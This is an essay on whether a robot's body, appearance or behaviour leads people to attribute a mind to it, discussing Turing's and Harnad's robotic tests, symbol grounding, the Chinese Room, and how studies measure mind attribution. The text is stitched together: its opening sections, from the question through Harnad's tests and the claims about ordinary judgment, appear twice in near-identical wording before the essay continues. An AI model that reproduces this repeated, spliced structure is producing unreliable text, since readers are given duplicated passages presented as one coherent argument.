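# Does a robot's body, its looks or its behavior lead people to see a mind in it?

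## The question and its link to robotic versions of the Turing test

People sometimes treat robots as if they think, want or feel. This is an example of mind attribution, which means judging that something has mental states or behaving as if it does. People can attribute a mind to something that has none, or fail to recognize one that exists, so research on mind attribution studies the people making the attribution. Anthropomorphism is broader and includes seeing any humanlike quality in something nonhuman, such as a face in the front of a car.

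Researchers who study human-robot interaction mainly consider whether a robot's body, looks or behavior leads people to see a mind in it. The body may matter because a machine in the same room as someone could seem more like a person than a picture does. The effects of the three are hard to separate because robots that differ in one usually differ in the others. The outcome also varies, because people judge a robot's agency (the capacity to plan and act) separately from its experience (the capacity to feel).

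The answer also matters to philosophers. Some versions of the Turing test require a machine to act in the physical world as people do before anyone credits it with a mind. The usual defense of this requirement includes claims about how people judge minds in daily life, which experiments can test.

### Turing's test and the hidden body

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. In its first form, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He expected that within about fifty years computers would play so well that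 an average interrogator would have at most a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes of questioning.

Turing had the players type their answers because he wanted to separate people's physical capacities from their intellectual ones, and he saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh. The interrogator may not see, touch or hear the players, which hides their looks, and may not ask for practical demonstrations, which excludes physical action. Turing gave no separate argument for excluding physical action. He thought a machine could learn like a child without legs and perhaps without eyes, and he cited Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American writer, as proof that education needs only some channel between teacher and pupil. But he did not think a body was useless for building a thinking machine, and he also wanted engineers to try giving a machine the best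 sense organs money can buy and teaching it by pointing at things and naming them.

Large language models, programs that learn to write from huge amounts of text, now pass the typed test. In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), people chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then picked the one they thought was human. When the machine was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, told to adopt a humanlike persona, they took it for the human in 73 percent of games. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, the 2026 announcement of the study's journal publication, Jones said that with the right prompts such models match people's tone, directness, humor and fallibility. Judges also struggled in Finnish. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), they were right in 17 of 36 completed games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3.

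### Harnad's robotic test

In *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1991) accepted the idea of such a test but objected to restricting it to words. His argument starts from the philosophical problem of other minds. The only mind I can observe directly is my own, and I can never verify that anyone else has one. I still don't seriously doubt that other people have minds, and my reason is that they act as I do. If a machine did everything people do, so that nobody could tell the difference, I would have no better reason to deny it a mind than to deny my neighbor one.

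Turing had said something similar when he wrote of the "polite convention that everyone thinks". Harnad added that "everything people do" includes recognizing objects, picking them up, sorting them and describing them. A test that covers only typing leaves most of this out, so the candidate has to be a robot. Harnad did not take passing the test as proof of a mind, because a robot could pass and still feel nothing, and no observation would reveal this.

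Harnad first labeled his tests TT, TTT and TTTT and later switched to numbers. The clearest definitions are those of Harnad (2008), in *The Annotation Game*:

- T2 requires that nobody can tell the candidate from a person by what it can do in words. This is Turing's typed test.
- T3 requires the same for everything people can do, in words and in the physical world. This is the robotic Turing test.
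- T4 requires, in addition, that the candidate works as people do on the inside, in every respect that a neuroscientist could measure.

All three tests are much harder than a party game. Harnad compares Turing's 70 percent forecast to an opinion poll and instead requires a candidate that nobody can tell from a person, for a lifetime if necessary. He also excludes simulated robots in simulated worlds, comparing them to a simulated airplane, which does not fly.

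One reason not to stop at T2 is the symbol grounding problem, which is how words come to be about things. Someone who knew no language and had only a dictionary would go from one meaningless string of signs to another. Harnad concluded that at least some words must get their meaning from direct interaction with objects, through the senses and movement.

The other reason comes from the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined answering letters in Chinese by following a program's rules by hand. His replies would be perfect, but he would understand none of them, so a computer that runs the same rules need not understand them either. Harnad pointed out that this argument fails against a robot that acts as if it sees. If Searle receives only the signals from the robot's sensors, he is not doing everything the robot does, and if he does the sensors' work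 by looking at the objects himself, he sees them.

In making the grounding argument, Harnad found it hard to imagine a machine that could chat coherently about the world until doomsday on hearsay alone, and suspected that only a machine with robotic abilities could do it. Language models have made this prediction look much less safe. In an exchange with GPT-4 published in *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) granted that the model could use language "to an astounding extent" but held that it does not understand, because it lacks direct sensorimotor grounding. Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, had already allowed that a pure symbol system might pass T2, and held that the Chinese Room would then show it to be mindless. Nobody has strictly refuted the prediction, since five-minute games are much shorter than a lifelong correspondence. But it now gives the case for T3 less support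 than it did in 1991, so the case depends more on Searle's argument and on the appeal to how people judge one another.

### Two claims about ordinary judgment

That appeal contains two claims about human psychology. The first is that people judge whether others have minds by how they perform, not by their looks or what is inside them. The second is that performance in the physical world counts toward that judgment.

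Harnad makes one claim about how people should treat a robot's looks and another about how they do. The first is firm: looking like a machine is not a good enough reason to deny something a mind. Harnad thinks Turing should have separated appearance from performance, and that he separated verbal from nonverbal performance only because he had not thought the matter through. The second claim is more of a hunch. Harnad judged that a robotic exterior no longer carried much risk of bias, since audiences had already taken to the metal robots of *Star Wars*. This evidence is weak because screenwriters gave those robots a full set of human abilities. Their popularity suggests at most that metal does not put people off when the performance is complete. Every laboratory robot falls far short of that performance, so its looks might make people much more or less likely to see a mind in it. Harnad also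 suggested that Turing may have hidden the candidate for fear that a robotic appearance would hopelessly bias the judges.

Harnad offers a thought experiment about whether a robot's insides matter. Suppose you learn today that engineers built nine close friends you have known for forty years. Three work differently from people inside, three have humanlike nervous systems made of synthetic materials, and three match people down to the molecule. Harnad asks which of them may now lose their civil rights. He expects the answer to be none, and adds that brain scans play no part in how people deal with each other day to day. However, I find nothing in the case that shows whether looks matter, because you never suspected that any of the nine had been built.

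## The question and its link to robotic versions of the Turing test

People sometimes treat robots as if they think, want or feel. Mind attribution means judging that something has mental states, or behaving as if it does. People can attribute a mind to something that has none, or fail to attribute one to something that has it, so research on mind attribution is research on people. Anthropomorphism is broader and includes seeing any humanlike quality in something nonhuman, such as a face in the front of a car.

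Researchers who study human-robot interaction focus on three main reasons people might see a mind in a robot, which are its body, its looks and its behavior. A body may matter because a machine in the same room could seem more like a person than a picture does. The effects of the three are hard to separate because robots that differ in one usually differ in the others. Seeing a mind can also mean different things, since people judge a robot's agency (the capacity to plan and act) separately from its experience (the capacity to feel).

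The answer also matters to philosophers. Some versions of the Turing test require a machine to act in the physical world as people do before anyone credits it with a mind. The usual defense of that requirement includes claims about how people judge minds in daily life, which experiments can check.

### Turing's test and the hidden body

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator in a separate room exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and the new question is whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Turing expected that within about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would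 have at most a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes.

Turing had the players type their answers because he wanted to separate people's physical capacities from their intellectual ones, and he saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh. The interrogator may not see, touch or hear the players, so their looks cannot affect the verdict. The interrogator also may not ask for practical demonstrations, which rules out physical action, but Turing gave no separate argument for this rule. He thought a machine that learned like a child could do without legs and perhaps eyes, and he cited Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American writer, as evidence that education needs only some means of communication between teacher and pupil. But he did not think a body useless for building a thinking machine, and he also wanted people to try giving a machine the best sense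 organs money can buy and teaching it by pointing at things and naming them.

Large language models, programs that learn to write from huge amounts of text, now pass the typed test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time and then pick the human. When the machine was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with instructions to adopt a humanlike persona, they took it for the human 73 percent of the time. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's 2026 announcement of the study's journal publication, Jones said that with the right prompts such models match people's tone, directness, humor and fallibility. Models can also fool judges in Finnish. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges finished 36 games with 17 correct verdicts, 16 wrong ones and 3 undecided.

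### Harnad's robotic test

In *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1991) accepted the idea of such a test but objected to restricting it to words. His argument starts from the philosophical problem of other minds. A person can directly observe only their own mind and cannot verify that anyone else has one. Yet hardly anyone seriously doubts that other people have minds, because other people act as we do. If a machine did everything people do, and nobody could tell the difference, we would have no better reason to deny it a mind than to deny a neighbor one.

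Turing had made a similar point when he wrote of the "polite convention that everyone thinks". Harnad added that "everything people do" includes recognizing, handling and describing objects. A typing-only test leaves much of this out, so the candidate has to be a robot. He did not take passing as proof of a mind, because a robot could pass and still feel nothing, and no observation would reveal it.

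Harnad first labeled his tests TT, TTT and TTTT and later switched to numbers. The clearest definitions are those of Harnad (2008), in *The Annotation Game*:

- T2 requires that nobody can tell the candidate from a person by what it can do in words. This is Turing's typed test.
- T3 requires the same for everything people can do, in words and in the physical world. This is the robotic Turing test.
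- T4 requires, in addition, that the candidate works as people do on the inside, in every respect that a neuroscientist might study.

All three tests are much harder than a party game. Harnad compares Turing's 70 percent forecast to an opinion poll and requires a candidate that nobody can tell from a person, for a lifetime if necessary. He also excludes simulated robots in simulated worlds, comparing them to a simulated airplane, which does not fly.

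One reason to go beyond T2 is the symbol grounding problem, the problem of how words come to be about things. Someone who knew no language and had only a dictionary would go from one meaningless string of signs to the next without ever learning what any of them meant. Harnad concluded that at least some words must get their meaning from direct dealings with objects, through the senses and movement.

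The other reason comes from the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagined following by hand the rules of a program that perfectly answers letters written in Chinese. He argued that because he would produce the right replies without understanding them, a computer that runs the same rules does not understand them either. Harnad pointed out that this argument fails against a robot that acts as if it sees. If Searle received only the signals from the robot's sensors, he would not be doing everything the robot does, and if he did the sensors' work by looking at the objects himself, he would see.

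When Harnad made the grounding argument, he also found it hard to imagine a machine that could chat coherently about the world indefinitely on hearsay alone, and suspected that only a machine with robotic abilities would manage it. Language models have made that forecast look much less safe. After a written exchange with GPT-4, Harnad granted that it had the "doing" side of language "to an astounding extent" but still held that it does not understand, because it lacks direct sensorimotor grounding (*Language Writ Large*, 2024). He had already allowed that a pure symbol system might pass T2, and argued that the Chinese Room would then show it to be mindless (*Minds, Machines and Turing*, 2001). Nobody has strictly refuted the forecast, since five-minute games are far shorter than a lifelong correspondence. But it supports the case for T3 less than it did in 1991, so that case now depends more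 on Searle's argument and on the appeal to how people judge one another.

### Two claims about ordinary judgment

That appeal contains two claims about human psychology. The first is that people judge whether others have minds by their performance, not by their looks or what is inside them. The second is that performance in the physical world counts toward that judgment.

Harnad makes two claims about looks, one about what is reasonable and one about what people do. The first, which is firm, is that looking like a machine is not a good enough reason to deny something a mind. He thinks Turing should have drawn his line between appearance and performance, and drew it between verbal and nonverbal performance because he had not thought the matter through. The second claim is more of a hunch. Harnad suggested that Turing may have hidden the candidate for fear that a robotic appearance would hopelessly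 bias the judges, but he judged that this risk was no longer great, since audiences had already taken to the robot heroes of *Star Wars*. That is thin evidence, because screenwriters gave those robots far more ability than any real one had. Their popularity suggests at most that metal does not put people off when the performance is rich enough. Laboratory robots perform much less well, and their looks might make people considerably more or less likely to see a mind in them.

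Harnad uses a thought experiment to ask whether inner workings matter. Someone learns that engineers built nine of their close friends, all of whom they have known for forty years. Three work differently from people inside, three have humanlike inner workings made of synthetic materials, and three match people down to the molecule. Harnad asks which of them may now lose their civil rights. He expects the answer to be none, and adds that people don't use brain scans in their everyday dealings with each other. The case doesn't show whether looks matter, because all nine must have looked human to go unsuspected for forty years.

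The line between looks and performance is also not always clear. Harnad counts facial expression as performance and facial shape as appearance, and he leaves open whether blushing belongs to T3 or T4. An experimenter who gives a robot a movable mouth changes both its face and its behavior.

The claim about physical performance is the weaker of the two, at least as psychology. Harnad conceded that words alone may be enough to convince people, just as letters from a pen pal they had never seen would. He even expected people to hesitate before switching off a lifelong pen pal that turned out to be a computer, whatever they thought of the Chinese Room argument. Physical action mostly gives a judge more chances to see the candidate fail. It could still add little to anyone's willingness to see a mind in a machine that already talks convincingly.

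People's judgments matter here because the test relies on them. Harnad sets an empirical criterion, that the candidate really has all the capacities, and an intuitive one, that people cannot tell it from one of themselves. He warns that people's ability to read minds could mislead them about artifacts, since it evolved for other humans. If a soft face or a shared room changes people's judgments while the robot's performance stays the same, those judgments depend on something that T3 leaves out. Whether that would count against the test is a separate question.

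### Four things that go by the name of embodiment

To test these claims, researchers must decide what "a body" means, and they disagree. In *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots*, Deng, Mutlu and Matarić (2019) report that philosophers use "embodiment" mainly for an agent's capacity to sense and move, whereas their own work on robots focuses on bodily presence. They also list six notions from earlier work, ranging from mutual influence between a system and its surroundings (a standard that a bacterium meets) to having a living body. Experiments on mind attribution need separate names for four things.

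The differences are easier to see with a real robot. *AI or Human?* (Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell, 2025) used IVO, a two-armed robot in Barcelona that answers visitors' questions and takes parcels from them. Suppose some visitors meet IVO in the laboratory and others watch it over a live video link.

Sensorimotor embodiment is the ability to sense the physical world and act in it. IVO detects a visitor, comes closer, holds out an arm and carries the parcel away. It has these abilities whether people watch it on video or in the room. A virtual agent, an animated character that exists only on a screen or in virtual reality, lacks them, however lifelike it is.

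Presence is a relation between the robot and the onlooker. IVO is a co-present robot to someone in the laboratory with it and a filmed robot to someone watching over the video link. Deng and colleagues call being in the same place "colocation" and use "copresence" for something that virtual agents can also provide, so readers have to check what each study means by "copresence".

How human a robot looks depends on its shape and surface. A humanoid has a roughly human body plan but is plainly a machine, whereas an android has skin, hair and clothes that make it resemble a real person. A silicone face could make IVO look more human without adding to its abilities.

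Whether a robot behaves like a human depends on what it says and does, and on its timing. Hriscu and colleagues changed IVO's timing without changing its body, by making the language model that ran it wait one second plus about 0.3 seconds per character, to copy the pace of a human typist.

T3 requires sensing, acting and humanlike behavior, but not a humanlike appearance. A judge's presence in the room affects only how well they can see the robot perform. The most obvious experiment compares visitors who meet IVO in the room with visitors who see it over a video link. IVO's sensorimotor abilities are the same in both cases, so a difference between the groups would show that presence matters, but it would be little evidence of whether people care that a robot can sense and act. The comparison is also imperfect because nobody can hand over a parcel through a screen.

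### Effect sizes and confidence intervals

Suppose that 50 visitors meet IVO in the room, another 50 watch it on video, and each rates from 1 to 7 the extent to which the robot has intentions. The average rating is 4.3 in the room group and 4.0 in the video group. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings spread around the average, is 1 in each group.

The effect size *d* is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, here (4.3 − 4.0) / 1 = 0.3. Psychologists conventionally call a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The effect size *r* expresses the same result as a correlation between being in the room and giving a high rating, on a scale from −1 to 1. With two groups of equal size, *r* = *d* / √(*d*² + 4), or about 0.15 here. Effects reported as *d* in one paper and *r* in another therefore need converting to the same measure before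 they can be compared.

Repeating the study with another hundred visitors would produce a somewhat different *d*. A 95 percent confidence interval gives a range for the true value, calculated by a method that captures that value in about 95 of every 100 repeated studies. In the example the interval runs from roughly −0.09 to 0.69, so the ratings are compatible with no effect of presence and also with a fairly large one. With 400 visitors in each group and the same averages, the interval would shrink to about 0.16 to 0.44, which excludes zero.

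In the actual experiment, Hriscu and colleagues ran a Turing test through the robot IVO, with no video group. A person operated the robot for 17 visitors and a language model operated it for another 17. Each visitor judged four interactions, and they were right in 71 of 136 cases, or 52 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 44 to 61 percent, which includes the 50 percent expected from guessing. The correct interval is probably wider, since four judgments from one visitor are not independent.

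This test was closer to T2 with a robot attached than to T3. Both operators used the same body, voice and movement programs, so visitors could judge only by words and timing. They took the human operator for an AI in 50 of 68 interactions and the AI for a human in only 15 of 68, so they answered "AI" about three times in four, whichever operator was in control. Their chance-level accuracy therefore does not mean that the language model came across as a person. Visitors often gave slow replies as a reason for their verdict, 53 times with the AI and 37 times with the human. There was no comparison group that exchanged the same messages by text, so it is unclear whether the robot's body, its synthetic voice or the delays pushed visitors toward "AI".

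## Choosing what counts as attributing a mind

A study of mind attribution needs a question about the robot itself. The visitors who met IVO in Barcelona had to say whether a person or an AI was operating it. Someone who answers "AI" may still think the robot understood them, while an answer of "human" gives no opinion of the robot. Other researchers have asked people to rate a robot's mental capacities or humanlikeness, to choose between explanations of its behavior, or to say whether it has a mind. Others have measured reaction times, gaze or brain activity. These measures can give different results for the same robot, so a study's findings can depend on which one it uses.

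### Ratings of agency and experience

The distinction between agency and experience comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), which used online surveys to compare 13 characters. The characters included people at several stages of life, a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey asked one question, such as which of two characters is more capable of feeling pain, and respondents answered it on a five-point scale for all 78 possible pairs. Eighteen surveys covered mental capacities, and six covered personal judgments, such as which character the respondent liked more. The analysis used 2,399 completed surveys.

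In *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) explain that a character's score for pain, for example, is its average rating across its 12 comparisons and everyone who took the pain survey. To find capacities whose scores rose and fell together from one character to the next, they used principal components analysis, which replaces many correlated scores with a few dimensions. They found two dimensions. Experience, which included hunger, fear, pain and joy, accounted for 88 percent of the variance. Agency, which included self-control, morality, memory and planning, accounted for another 8 percent.

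Some capacities fit mainly one dimension, while others fit both about equally. Hunger has a loading (a measure of how closely an item follows a dimension) of 0.97 on experience and 0.15 on agency, and self-control has nearly the reverse. But consciousness loads 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency, and thought loads 0.68 on experience and 0.73 on agency. Asking whether a robot thinks or is conscious therefore does little to separate the two dimensions. Questions about hunger, pain, self-control and memory separate them better.

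The survey's respondents saw a photo of Kismet and read that the robot perceives "natural social signals" and answers with its gaze, face, posture and babbling, but none of them met it. Theriault and Young (2014) cite the survey for the idea that people may see a robot as able to form complex goals but less able to feel pain or fear. Later work mostly agrees. According to the literature review in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), people see less experience than agency in AI systems, and their ratings of experience vary less. If most people rate a robot's experience near the bottom of the scale whatever it does, a change in those ratings will be hard to detect in an experiment.

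The method has two weaknesses for anyone who wants to reuse it. First, the scores are relative, so Kismet's score depends on what else is in the comparison. Replacing God with a toaster would raise Kismet's agency score even if people's views of Kismet stayed the same. Second, the HRI Scale Database (2025), a collection of reviewed scales at George Mason University, lists no reliability statistic for the survey and no formal validation of its items, because of the unusual comparison format.

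A study of a single robot has no pairs to compare, so researchers have to turn the items into ordinary ratings. Suppose a visitor rates IVO from 1 to 7 and gives it 5 for planning, 6 for memory and 4 for self-control, but 1 for pain, 1 for fear and 4 for joy. The agency score is the average of the first three ratings, which is 5, and the experience score is the average of the last three, which is 2. Averaging all six gives 3.5, which hides that the visitor sees more agency than experience in IVO.

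Keeping the agency and experience scores separate also matters for understanding how people would treat a robot. In the survey, characters rated higher in agency tended to be judged more deserving of punishment for causing a death (*r* = 0.82, against 0.22 for experience). Reluctance to harm a character was instead linked to its experience score (*r* = 0.85, against 0.26 for agency).

Psychologists disagree about the number of dimensions and have proposed models with one, three and five. Bertram Malle's version for robots has three, with 20 items in all. Affective capacity includes "feeling happy", social-moral capacity includes "telling right from wrong", and reality-interaction capacity includes "moving on their own". The last dimension can cause trouble in a study of bodies, because a person who rates a robot higher than a chatbot on moving on its own has described the two machines correctly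 and need not have seen more mind in the robot.

### Scales of humanlikeness

The Godspeed questionnaires pose a similar problem for studies of looks. Bartneck, Croft and Kulic wrote them for engineers who want to evaluate a robot without getting a psychology degree (*Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety*, 2009). Bartneck has collected translations into many languages.

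The anthropomorphism questionnaire has five pairs of words, and people mark a point from 1 to 5 between the words in each pair:

- fake / natural
- machinelike / humanlike
- unconscious / conscious
- artificial / lifelike
- moving rigidly / moving elegantly

The score is the average of the five marks, but only the "unconscious / conscious" pair is plainly about a mind. Suppose a robot gets silicone skin and smoother motors, and people raise their marks by one point on each of the other four pairs. The score goes up by 0.8, a big change on a five-point scale, even though nobody thinks the robot is more conscious.

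Bartneck and colleagues report that the anthropomorphism scale has good reliability, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86 to 0.93 across studies, well above the usual minimum of 0.7. Alpha is high when people who give high marks on one item also tend to give them on the others, which they would do even if all five items mostly measured appearance. The separate animacy scale, which measures how alive a robot seems, repeats the pair "artificial / lifelike", so some of the correlation between the two scales comes from this shared item.

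### Tests of the intentional stance

Researchers can also look at how people explain what a robot does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting behavior. People take the physical stance when they expect heated water to boil, and the design stance when they expect a button to do what its maker intended. They take the intentional stance when they predict behavior from beliefs and desires.

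Schellen and Wykowska (2019), in *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots*, describe a questionnaire that uses photographs of iCub, a humanoid robot, to test whether people explain its behavior in terms of beliefs and desires. In one item, iCub receives three coins and looks at them, and people choose between "Because iCub thinks it deserves more" and "Because iCub is counting." The simplest score is the share of scenarios in which a person picks the explanation in terms of beliefs and desires, so 12 such choices out of 30 would give 40 percent.

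People can answer the questionnaire without having heard of Dennett, and nobody asks them directly whether the robot has a mind. But they have to choose between two prewritten sentences, and might not have used either themselves. Counting can itself be considered a mental activity, so the score measures which wording people prefer more than whether they attribute mental states to the robot. The questionnaire also shows only one robot, in photographs, and people's answers may not match their reactions to a robot they meet.

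Earlier studies inferred the intentional stance from less direct signs. In one, mobile trash cans rolled toward litter, twisted and bowed, and children often put the litter in. The researchers concluded that the children had attributed an intention to the cans. I doubt this follows, because people also understand what a flashing seat-belt light is for without thinking that the car wants anything. Other researchers asked people which of Dennett's stances they had taken toward a remote-controlled chair, but to answer accurately, people must understand the theory and introspect reliably.

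### Rating capacities and saying "yes, it has a mind"

Koban and Banks (2024), in *It feels, therefore it is*, reanalyzed six studies with 967 participants to see whether capacity ratings predict whether people say a robot has a mind when asked directly. All six studies used the same humanoid, a Robothespian named Ray, which a hidden person controlled. Some participants met Ray and others saw it on video, in situations that ranged from games to moral dilemmas. All of them rated Ray on Malle's 20 items and then answered yes or no to whether it had "a mind".

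About half said yes. The published table shows 516 yes answers, or 53 percent, but its yes and no columns seem to be switched for the first study. The regression for that study implies that 30 percent said yes, but the table shows 70 percent. With the columns switched back, the total is 465 yes answers, or 48 percent.

The capacity ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were more mixed. Average ratings of Ray's ability to feel stayed below the midpoint of 4, ranging from 2.55 to 3.73 across the studies, while average ratings of its ability to perceive and act stayed above it, ranging from 4.59 to 5.53. A researcher could therefore use the same participants' answers to report accurately that people see Ray as an agent, that they doubt it can feel, or that they split evenly on whether it has a mind.

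The answers are still related. Koban and Banks report the relation as an odds ratio, where the odds are the number of people who say yes for each person who says no. With the other ratings held constant, each extra point for feeling multiplied the odds of a yes by 1.76, which would raise a 50 percent chance of a yes to 64 percent. Each extra point for perceiving and acting multiplied the odds by 1.40, which would raise the same chance to 58 percent. Social and moral capacity made no clear difference (odds ratio 1.08).

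However, the ratings were a poor substitute for the direct question. In the largest study, with 410 people, the reported accuracy figures imply that the ratings predicted about 74 percent of answers correctly. Always guessing "yes" would have been right 56 percent of the time.

The reanalysis shows that an experiment could raise agency ratings a good deal and hardly change the number of people who say that the robot has a mind. It does not establish that giving a robot more emotional expression makes people grant it a mind, because the participants gave both answers after seeing Ray, and some may have decided first that it had a mind and then rated its feelings to match. The reanalysis was also exploratory and covered only one robot.

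### Whether people believe the mental states are real

People say that Donald Duck wants his pancakes back, and nobody thinks they are describing a real duck. They may talk about robots in the same way because it helps them predict what the robot will do next. Some researchers conclude that people can attribute mental states to a robot without taking a view on whether those states are real.

Edoardo Datteri disagrees because he defines "attribute" differently. For him, attributing a belief to a robot means believing that the robot has it, so someone who only talks as if the robot had the belief has not attributed anything. This definition is narrower than the usual one, which also covers behavior. If Datteri's definition is right, a remark such as "it wants the cup" is only evidence of an attribution, and researchers need to find out separately whether the speaker means it.

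In the pilot study *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026), including Datteri, asked 66 people in Swedish to choose among three answers: today's robots have thoughts and intentions, they lack genuine ones, or "I don't know." They also answered for robots in principle, including future ones.

| Position | Today's robots | Robots in principle |
|---|---|---|
| Robots have (or can have) thoughts and intentions | 5% | 18% |
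| Robots lack (or cannot have) them | 71% | 52% |
| Don't know | 24% | 30% |

A yes-or-no question would have forced the people in the bottom row to pick a side, and might have left everyone unsure whether it was about current machines or possible ones. Most people also kept their position on robots in principle after 15 questions meant to make them reflect, including 31 of the 34 who had said that robots cannot have thoughts and intentions. The researchers acknowledge that yes-or-no questions have one advantage over a scale from 1 to 7, which makes the contentious assumption that having a mind is a matter of degree.

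Only 5 percent of this sample thought that today's robots have thoughts and intentions, whereas about half of Koban and Banks's participants said that Ray had a mind. The samples, wording and answer options all differ, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the gap. The studies also differ in a way that is especially relevant to experiments, because the Swedish speakers were judging robots in general, while Koban and Banks's participants had just watched a particular robot do something.

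An experiment on health interviews compared these two kinds of judgment in the same people. Participants saw a photo of a robot or human interviewer and read transcripts in which the interviewer was polite or impolite. They summarized the interview in their own words and marked whether each adjective in a list was true or false of the interviewer. Later they answered a survey on whether a robot interviewer would have moods, attitudes and feelings. Participants anthropomorphized the robot substantially in the summaries and adjectives, but very little in the survey.

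Part of that gap may come from the wording. "Polite" can describe a sentence as well as the attitude behind it, so calling a robot polite is a weaker claim than saying it has feelings. In the survey, people who had read about the robot interviewer also tended to anthropomorphize more than those who had read about the human one. A researcher who wants to know what people think of a particular robot should therefore name that robot in the question and ask soon after they have seen it.

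### Gaze, reaction times and brain activity

All the measures so far are explicit, meaning that researchers ask people for a judgment. The results depend on what people are willing to say, and some may be embarrassed to tell a researcher that a machine has feelings. With implicit measures, researchers infer the judgment from something people do without being asked for an opinion, and often without thinking about it.

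What people say about a robot can conflict with how they react to it. *Perspectives on agency* (Takayama, 2011) describes experiments with a fuzzy object, about the size of a beach ball, that moved, beeped and flashed lights. Adults denied that it was a true agent but still followed its "gaze" if it had responded to another person's actions. Takayama explains this by distinguishing how something seems in the moment from what people think on reflection. On this view, someone can react to a robot as an agent and sincerely deny that it is one, so neither response is wrong.

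A simpler explanation is that people turn their heads out of habit, just as they follow arrows. Following a gaze shows that a cue guided someone's attention, but not whether they attributed sight or intentions to the robot.

Brain measures raise the same difficulty. In studies that Schellen and Wykowska review, regions involved in thinking about other minds were more active when people believed that a person, rather than a program, was controlling the same robotic avatar. The belief therefore affects brain activity, but we can't infer from activity in those regions that someone believes a robot has a mind, since the regions may also respond to other things. In *Beyond human-likeness*, 42 people in a brain scanner played games against a person, a humanoid robot, a more mechanical robot and a computer. They attributed more mind to the more humanlike opponents, but how social an opponent seemed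 mattered at least as much.

Reaction times could show how readily people associate robots with mental words. The implicit association test works this way, comparing how quickly people sort different pairings of words or pictures. Schellen and Wykowska proposed this approach to the intentional stance as future work in 2019. Giebeler's later *In the Face of Uncertainty* presents a study design that tracks the mouse cursor while people rate 20 robots, on the assumption that a wavering path indicates uncertainty. But someone who hesitates before denying that a robot feels pain might be tempted to say yes, or might just find the question odd.

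Choices in a game are another implicit measure. In economic games that Schellen and Wykowska review, people cooperated less readily when they believed they were playing against a computer instead of a person. But someone may cooperate less with a computer simply because it has no use for the winnings. Implicit measures therefore can't establish whether people's explicit answers are true, and a study that includes both should report any disagreement between them. Pekçetin, Acarturk and Urgen (2024) designed a study that gives people both kinds of task in real time, with human and robot actors.

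### Matching the measure to the claim

Researchers have no agreed standard for what counts as attributing a mind. Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke (2022), in *Mental State Attribution to Robots*, reviewed 155 studies and traced some of the conflicting findings to differences in the kind of evidence used, such as self-report versus behavior or brain activity. They also found that people tend to attribute mental states to robots more than to computers, and to humans more than to robots, though socially interactive behavior appears to affect this pattern.

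A later review covered only self-report instruments for humanoid robots and kept 11 of the 501 papers it started with. Most of these instruments treat mind attribution as part of a tendency to anthropomorphize, although a person can anthropomorphize a robot without attributing a mind to it. The review also found no consensus on the definition or dimensions of mind attribution. Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke found many terms that researchers use in largely the same way, whereas *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution* (2024) calls the terminology inconsistent and proposes a shared set of terms.

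A practical rule is to write down the claim first, then ask whether the score could change even if the claim were false. If it could, the study needs a different measure or fewer items.

| Claim about people | Suitable measure | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| They think this robot can plan, or can feel | Separate agency and experience ratings | Items that describe the body or movement |
| They find it humanlike | Godspeed anthropomorphism scale | Reporting the score as mind attribution |
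| They explain its behavior by beliefs and desires | A choice between explanations of behavior they have seen | Wording that makes one option more appealing |
| They believe it really has a mind | A direct question about this robot, with a "don't know" option | Answers about robots in general |
| They react to it as they would to an agent | Gaze, choices in a game, reaction times or brain activity | Treating a reaction as a belief |

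One comparison is between visitors who meet IVO in the room and visitors who watch it on video. To test the claim that presence makes people think IVO can feel, the researcher should choose the experience rating as the main outcome before collecting any data. With five unrelated measures and no true effect on any of them, the chance that at least one reaches the usual 5 percent significance threshold is about 23 percent.

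## Comparing a robot in the room with one on a screen

To find out whether a body matters, researchers often compare a robot with a virtual agent. Only the robot has a body, but the two usually differ in other ways. Powers, Kiesler and colleagues (2007) discuss four differences in *Comparing a Computer Agent with a Humanoid Robot*. A robot has to obey physics, whereas an animated character can fly. A robot is physically close to the person. It may also give people a stronger sense of presence, and it is usually bigger than a figure on a computer monitor. If people see more mind in the robot, any of these differences could be the reason.

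### A filmed robot as the third condition

A robot on video has a real body but is not in the room, so it helps separate the effect of a real body from the effect of presence. Suppose one group of visitors meets IVO in the room, a second sees it over a live video link, and a third talks to an animated copy of it on the same screen. The video and animation groups both look at a screen, so a difference between them should come from whether the machine is real. A difference between the room and video groups should come from presence, as before. The two differences add up to the whole gap between the robot in the room and the animated copy.

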